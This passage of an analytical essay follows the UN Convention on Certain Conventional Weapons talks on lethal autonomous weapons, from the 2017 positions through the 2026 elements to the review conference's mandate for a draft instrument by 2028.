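The 2023 report, which followed sessions in March and May, was more specific. According to Digital Watch, the group concluded that states should limit the types of targets these weapons can attack, as well as the duration and scope of their operations. The group also called for proper operator training and said that armies must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. These limits are useful because commanders can act on them, but they were not binding. In November 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate rather than turning the report into a protocol.

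### Four positions

In 2017, 22 countries wanted a full ban, but they included none of the six that campaigners had named as already using weapons with some autonomy. The supporters' best argument was about timing. Panama warned that powerful interests would develop around the weapons and make them harder to control later. Chile argued that states which maintained that the weapons did not exist should not mind prohibiting them. Wareham (2017), in *The urgent need to retain human control of weapon systems*, added that an absolute ban would be easier to enforce than a set of rules and would stigmatise the weapons even among states that did not join it.

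Opponents replied that it was too early to prohibit something nobody had defined. Latvia warned that vague definitions give "imaginary satisfaction in conversation" and then cause states problems for decades. This was a good reason not to sign a treaty in 2017, but it didn't justify refusing to start work on one. Acheson pointed out that states could begin with a basic description and refine it as they went.

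The "two-tier" approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Cuba proposed a version in 2017 that would ban autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Brazil and the Non-Aligned Movement, which has more than 100 member states, also wanted a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, so supporters of this approach overlapped with supporters of a ban. Its advantage is that states need not treat every weapon alike. Spain, for example, wanted to exclude automated defences for ships and aircraft from the definition of autonomous weapons.

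The two-tier approach needs a line between the tiers, however, and in 2019 states agreed that autonomy is a spectrum on which such a line is difficult to draw. By 2022, one option before the group was to prohibit and regulate "on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law). If that means prohibiting only what the law already forbids, the upper tier would clarify the law but add no new limit. The lower tier could still restrict the time, place and type of target for weapons that are legal today.

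France and Germany defended a non-binding declaration as something states could achieve soon. Belgium, Spain, Switzerland and the European Union supported them, and Argentina, Brazil and Chile were willing to accept a declaration as a step towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch objected that such proposals would delay a ban and seemed to assume that armies would acquire the weapons. China and Russia both rejected a declaration in 2017, and under the consensus rule either country could block it as easily as a treaty.

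The United States did change its position on this point. In 2017 it opposed any agreement, binding or political, and said it was too early even to define the weapons. In 2022 it and five allies proposed a set of principles in a paper published by the United Nations (2022). The principles apply especially to weapons whose operator relies on the machine to select targets and has not identified a specific target before activating it. That description is close to the definition campaigners had been using for years.

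The view that existing law suffices is stronger than its critics often allow. Humanitarian law covers every weapon, including future ones, and already forbids attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from which the campaign group takes its name, also requires states to check whether new weapons are legal. Russia and the United States argued that autonomy could improve compliance by making attacks more precise. Britain later called a treaty that hampered such technology "counterproductive", in a reply quoted by UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations.

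Austria answered that each state carries out these legal checks at its own discretion, so they create no common standard. An international panel of scientists added that machine-learning functions are difficult to review. Sri Lanka questioned whether law written to govern human conduct would work when a machine makes the choice. Britain's own reasoning also weakens its case. If fully autonomous weapons are almost certainly illegal and Britain does not intend to build them, a ban would require it to give up little. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, asked why Britain would let other people use weapons it did not want itself.

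### Leaving the CCW

Before the expert group first met, campaigners already had an alternative, which was to negotiate a ban outside the CCW. If the CCW could not produce a ban, Wareham wrote, it might be time "to leave this inconclusive talk shop". States that wanted to prohibit landmines and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, had negotiated treaties elsewhere in 1997 and 2008 after the CCW failed to act decisively. Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada, writing in the same newsletter as Wareham, credited national laws and the actions of a few countries with starting both efforts.

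The appeal of this route is that no opponent can veto the text. Acheson (2017), in *These are the droids we're looking for*, complained that the vast majority of states were ready to act on autonomous weapons but a minority was blocking them. Most of the objectors she meant had nuclear weapons and were also developing autonomous weapons.

The drawback of negotiating a treaty outside the CCW is that opponents can stay out of it. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty, whereas all the major military powers belong to the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group from 2024, considered this decisive in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. He preferred to take extra time to reach an agreement with everybody on board rather than end up with a quick fix that the leading military states did not support.

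Wareham answered that a ban creates a norm that influences even states outside it. That is plausible for landmines, which had many easily identified victims when states banned them. A weapon is harder to stigmatise when investigators need its wreckage and code to establish that anyone used it. But the Dutch ambassador's argument also has a gap, because Russia could weaken a protocol during the Geneva talks and then never accept it.

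## The UN talks from 2024 to November 2026

In November 2023 the parties gave the expert group a mandate to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", along with other possible measures. Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept this because an instrument can be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so a government could help write the elements without saying which it wanted. The chair read the mandate aloud when the group's last session opened and added that delegates had to deliver "nothing less, but also nothing more", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript.

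The chair, Robert in den Bosch, had 30 days of formal meetings, ten a year from 2024 to 2026. During the second session of 2024 he proposed a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. He later told the preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that working on a text had moved delegates from political positions to legal, military and technical questions.

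Support for negotiations grew during this period. In September 2025, 42 states that wanted to move on to negotiations made a joint statement. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, described the statement as one of the session's highlights in *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft.

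The parties showed less urgency at their own annual meeting. They had planned three days for it in November 2025 but cut it to one, skipped the general debate and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Robert in den Bosch told Reuters in March 2026 that "we will be overtaken by technological developments" if states waited (bdnews24, 2026).

When the last session opened on 31 August 2026, the group had 30 hours of meeting time left. In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on Thursday morning, and the group adopted its report on Friday 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced the agreement the next day, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In den Bosch called the elements "a monumental result". Many delegations were less enthusiastic. Norway had described Thursday's draft as a "razor-thin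 landing zone" that hardly reflected its ambitions.

### What the elements contain

The group began with a definition, which it called a "characterization" and left open to later changes. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives the fullest account of it. Under this definition, a lethal autonomous weapon combines weapons with technological components, can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, and can cause death. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people who plan or carry out the attack choose the specific target and when to attack it.

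Before the group adopted this wording, in den Bosch put on record, in a session that the United Nations transcribed, that delegates had understood it to refer to a weapon's capability, whatever its designers intended. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid the label by describing a drone as a scout.

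He also explained that people may choose a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation they have identified, without making the weapon autonomous. The weapon is autonomous if they choose only a category and the machine decides which objects in it to attack. Russia could still argue that the propane tanks at the Zaporizhzhia gas station were a specific group, even though the machine was to choose which tank to attack.

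The group required "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of a weapon complies with the law. Earlier drafts had the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Another United Nations transcript shows that Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the group had made clear that humans exercise the control. The wording was a real change from 2019, when American objections kept the stand-alone phrase "human control" out of the group's report. In September 2026 the United States praised the paragraphs on control as a critical advance.

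States can still disagree about how much control is enough. Italy noted that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Turkey put on record that the wording creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia called human control important and said that each state should decide what form it takes. The elements leave this question as open as the 2019 principle on human–machine interaction did.

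The practical limits are more useful to a commander. To comply with humanitarian law, states are to keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command and set appropriate limits on the types of target and on an operation's scale, duration and area. Where feasible, people should be able to stop or disable the weapon. The group had agreed on similar limits in 2023. Nobody has fixed how many hours or square kilometres are appropriate, and the answer would differ between an empty sea and a city.

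The measures to reduce risk apply throughout a weapon's life. They include precautions against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. People must also be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. In den Bosch had softened this requirement on 3 September. According to a UN transcript, he told delegates that states could hardly ensure that people understood the effects, so he had changed the wording to ensuring that the effects "can be understood".

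The group repeated the 2019 principle that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. None of this is binding, and Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the elements reflects only obligations a state already has. Turkey added that the group's work should not serve as a step towards a treaty, although Austria and many others wanted it to be one.

### What states cut or never agreed

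The most controversial deletion was paragraph 34 of earlier drafts. According to Chile's statement in a UN transcript, it prohibited states from manufacturing weapons they could not use in accordance with humanitarian law. Cuba said most delegations supported the paragraph. Austria, Brazil, New Zealand and the Philippines also regretted losing it.

In den Bosch removed the paragraph, which restated the existing obligation not to build illegal autonomous weapons, because delegations disagreed over its verb. Some rejected "shall" because it is treaty language. He thought "should" would be worse, since it might suggest that existing obligations were optional, so he left the matter for possible future negotiations. His reasoning was sound, but it is odd that the group could not restate this obligation after three years of work on these weapons.

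At the preparatory meeting the week after the adoption, Austria complained that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

The group seems to have dropped a provision on modified weapons late in the talks. On 3 September Peru welcomed the draft's requirement of legal reviews, including for weapons that a state had substantially modified. A week later France listed reviews of modified systems among the elements missing from the report, and the United States said the group had run out of time to agree on them. The omission matters most for piloted drones that become autonomous through a software update. France also said the report did not cover limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters, or the technical details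 of testing.

Other gaps concern the machine's reasoning. Chile objected that the draft no longer gave explainability the same weight as predictability, reliability and traceability. Another delegation, in a session transcribed by the United Nations, said the difficulty was that these terms have separate technical meanings. It suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment. That would be a sensible test, but an army would still have to decide how predictable and explainable a system must be to meet it.

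The Red Cross wanted prohibitions that the group never accepted. In a working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) called for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and for limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is always such an objective, but a truck or a school becomes a military objective only through its use. People are even harder for a machine to judge because they may be wounded or surrendering.

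The ICRC also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict. 日本時事新聞 reports that the proposal had broad support but was left out of the final text. In a later paper, the ICRC wrote that the group had failed to agree on the content of prohibitions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. France, however, found "clear prohibitions" in the report. Both descriptions are defensible if the prohibitions only restate existing law, as Turkey understood them. The group had adopted the outline of the two-tier approach but had not put a new ban in the upper tier.

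### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts recommended that the review conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus on the group's future work. At the preparatory meeting, Austria, South Africa and Switzerland asked for negotiations. Panama doubted that the group should continue if it would only repeat the discussions of the past ten years, and proposed at most five meeting days in that case. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". India wanted more time for deliberation. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

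By the time the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, the two camps had put their proposals in writing. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol within a year. They argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements in negotiations rather than in another round of discussion. The United States proposed a non-binding text.

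| | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' meeting in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year for five years |
| Decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report to the parties' meeting in 2028 | 10 days a year for two years |

The United States argued that states could revise a non-binding text as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its argument that autonomy could protect civilians, and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is good, but the one about speed is weaker because the first American version would not have been due until two years after the seven states' draft protocol.

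A conference document also contained a proposal for a draft protocol in 2028 and 15 meeting days a year. The parties took the 2028 deadline from that proposal and the ten days a year from the American one. The group will therefore have 20 days in total, and the seven states had wanted more than that for 2027 alone.

### Russia's objections and the final decision

Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to diplomats in Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The dispute was probably about who besides states could take part. In August Russia had accepted the expert group's rules only with conditions on the participation of non-governmental and regional organisations. Russia said its agreement would lapse if any of them made accusations against a state. It also insisted that the arrangement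 set no precedent for other CCW meetings, so the argument could start again in November.

The parties adopted neither an agenda nor rules of procedure, so they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the main purpose of a review conference. They also left out the introductory part of the final declaration because they could not agree on it. The final document does not identify the states that objected, so it is unclear whether Russia alone was responsible for all of this.

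The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November, but negotiators argued for hours that night over a few words and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday. They endorsed the elements and gave the group a new mandate, which 日本時事新聞 describes from the adopted version of the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11.

The group must again work "without prejudging its nature", as in 2023, but this time it must write the instrument itself and not just its elements. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument should set out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states can put those rules into practice. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying and developing. Its report will recommend what legal status the instrument should have, and in particular whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

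The wording lets both supporters and opponents of a treaty keep pursuing their aims. Supporters have a text to work on and an explicit reference to a protocol. But the group's work and its report require consensus, so one opposing state can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028. Supporters can also refuse to recommend a non-binding text, so the group could finish its draft without agreeing on its legal status.

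The next sessions will run from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and the chair will report on progress to the parties' meeting of 10 to 12 November. The ten days of meetings will cost an estimated $348,700. The lack of a similar sum, a "few hundred thousand dollars", held up the talks in 2017. The parties also agreed to add a full-time employee to the convention's small support unit. The next review conference is due in 2031.

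### The majority and its limits

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states favoured a binding agreement. Reuters put the number at around 100. The 70 or so states counted in August are not a comparable figure, because that count covered states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's particular text.

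The majority is even larger at the UN General Assembly in New York. Its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), adopted on 1 December, followed similar resolutions in 2023 and 2024. In it, the Assembly affirmed that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. That is broader than the expert group's focus on armed conflict, and it could matter if police forces ever used such weapons.

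On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, went further and called on CCW parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The General Assembly adopts resolutions by majority, but those on disarmament are recommendations, so the vote did not bind the parties to the CCW. The CCW is a separate treaty whose parties decide by consensus. The United States and Russia cast only two of the 177 votes in New York, but in Geneva three weeks later, either could have blocked the negotiations that 163 states had asked for.

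One argument for giving the minority this power is that if Japan joined a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea or the United States, it would accept limits while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated, as 日本時事新聞 points out. But it also lets the states with the most to lose from a rule decide whether it exists. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials think states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW.

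### Reactions to the outcome

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told reporters the decision was a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and proof that diplomacy can "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News. But she acknowledged that the glass was "half full or half empty", because Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. Both had reasons to stress the positive, since Thöni had brokered the decision and Nakamitsu's office supports the talks.

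The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and regretted the lack of a clear mandate to start negotiating at once. It took some encouragement from the number of states that had supported negotiations, which it called a strong signal. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said delay put civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the 2017 letter, said states had agreed that it was "sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", while the weapons enabled atrocities.

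Tegmark's description is slightly unfair, because the group now has, for the first time, a deadline for drafting an instrument. His complaint about time is harder to dismiss, because even if every state agrees in 2028 to adopt a protocol, it will bind no state until twenty have accepted it.
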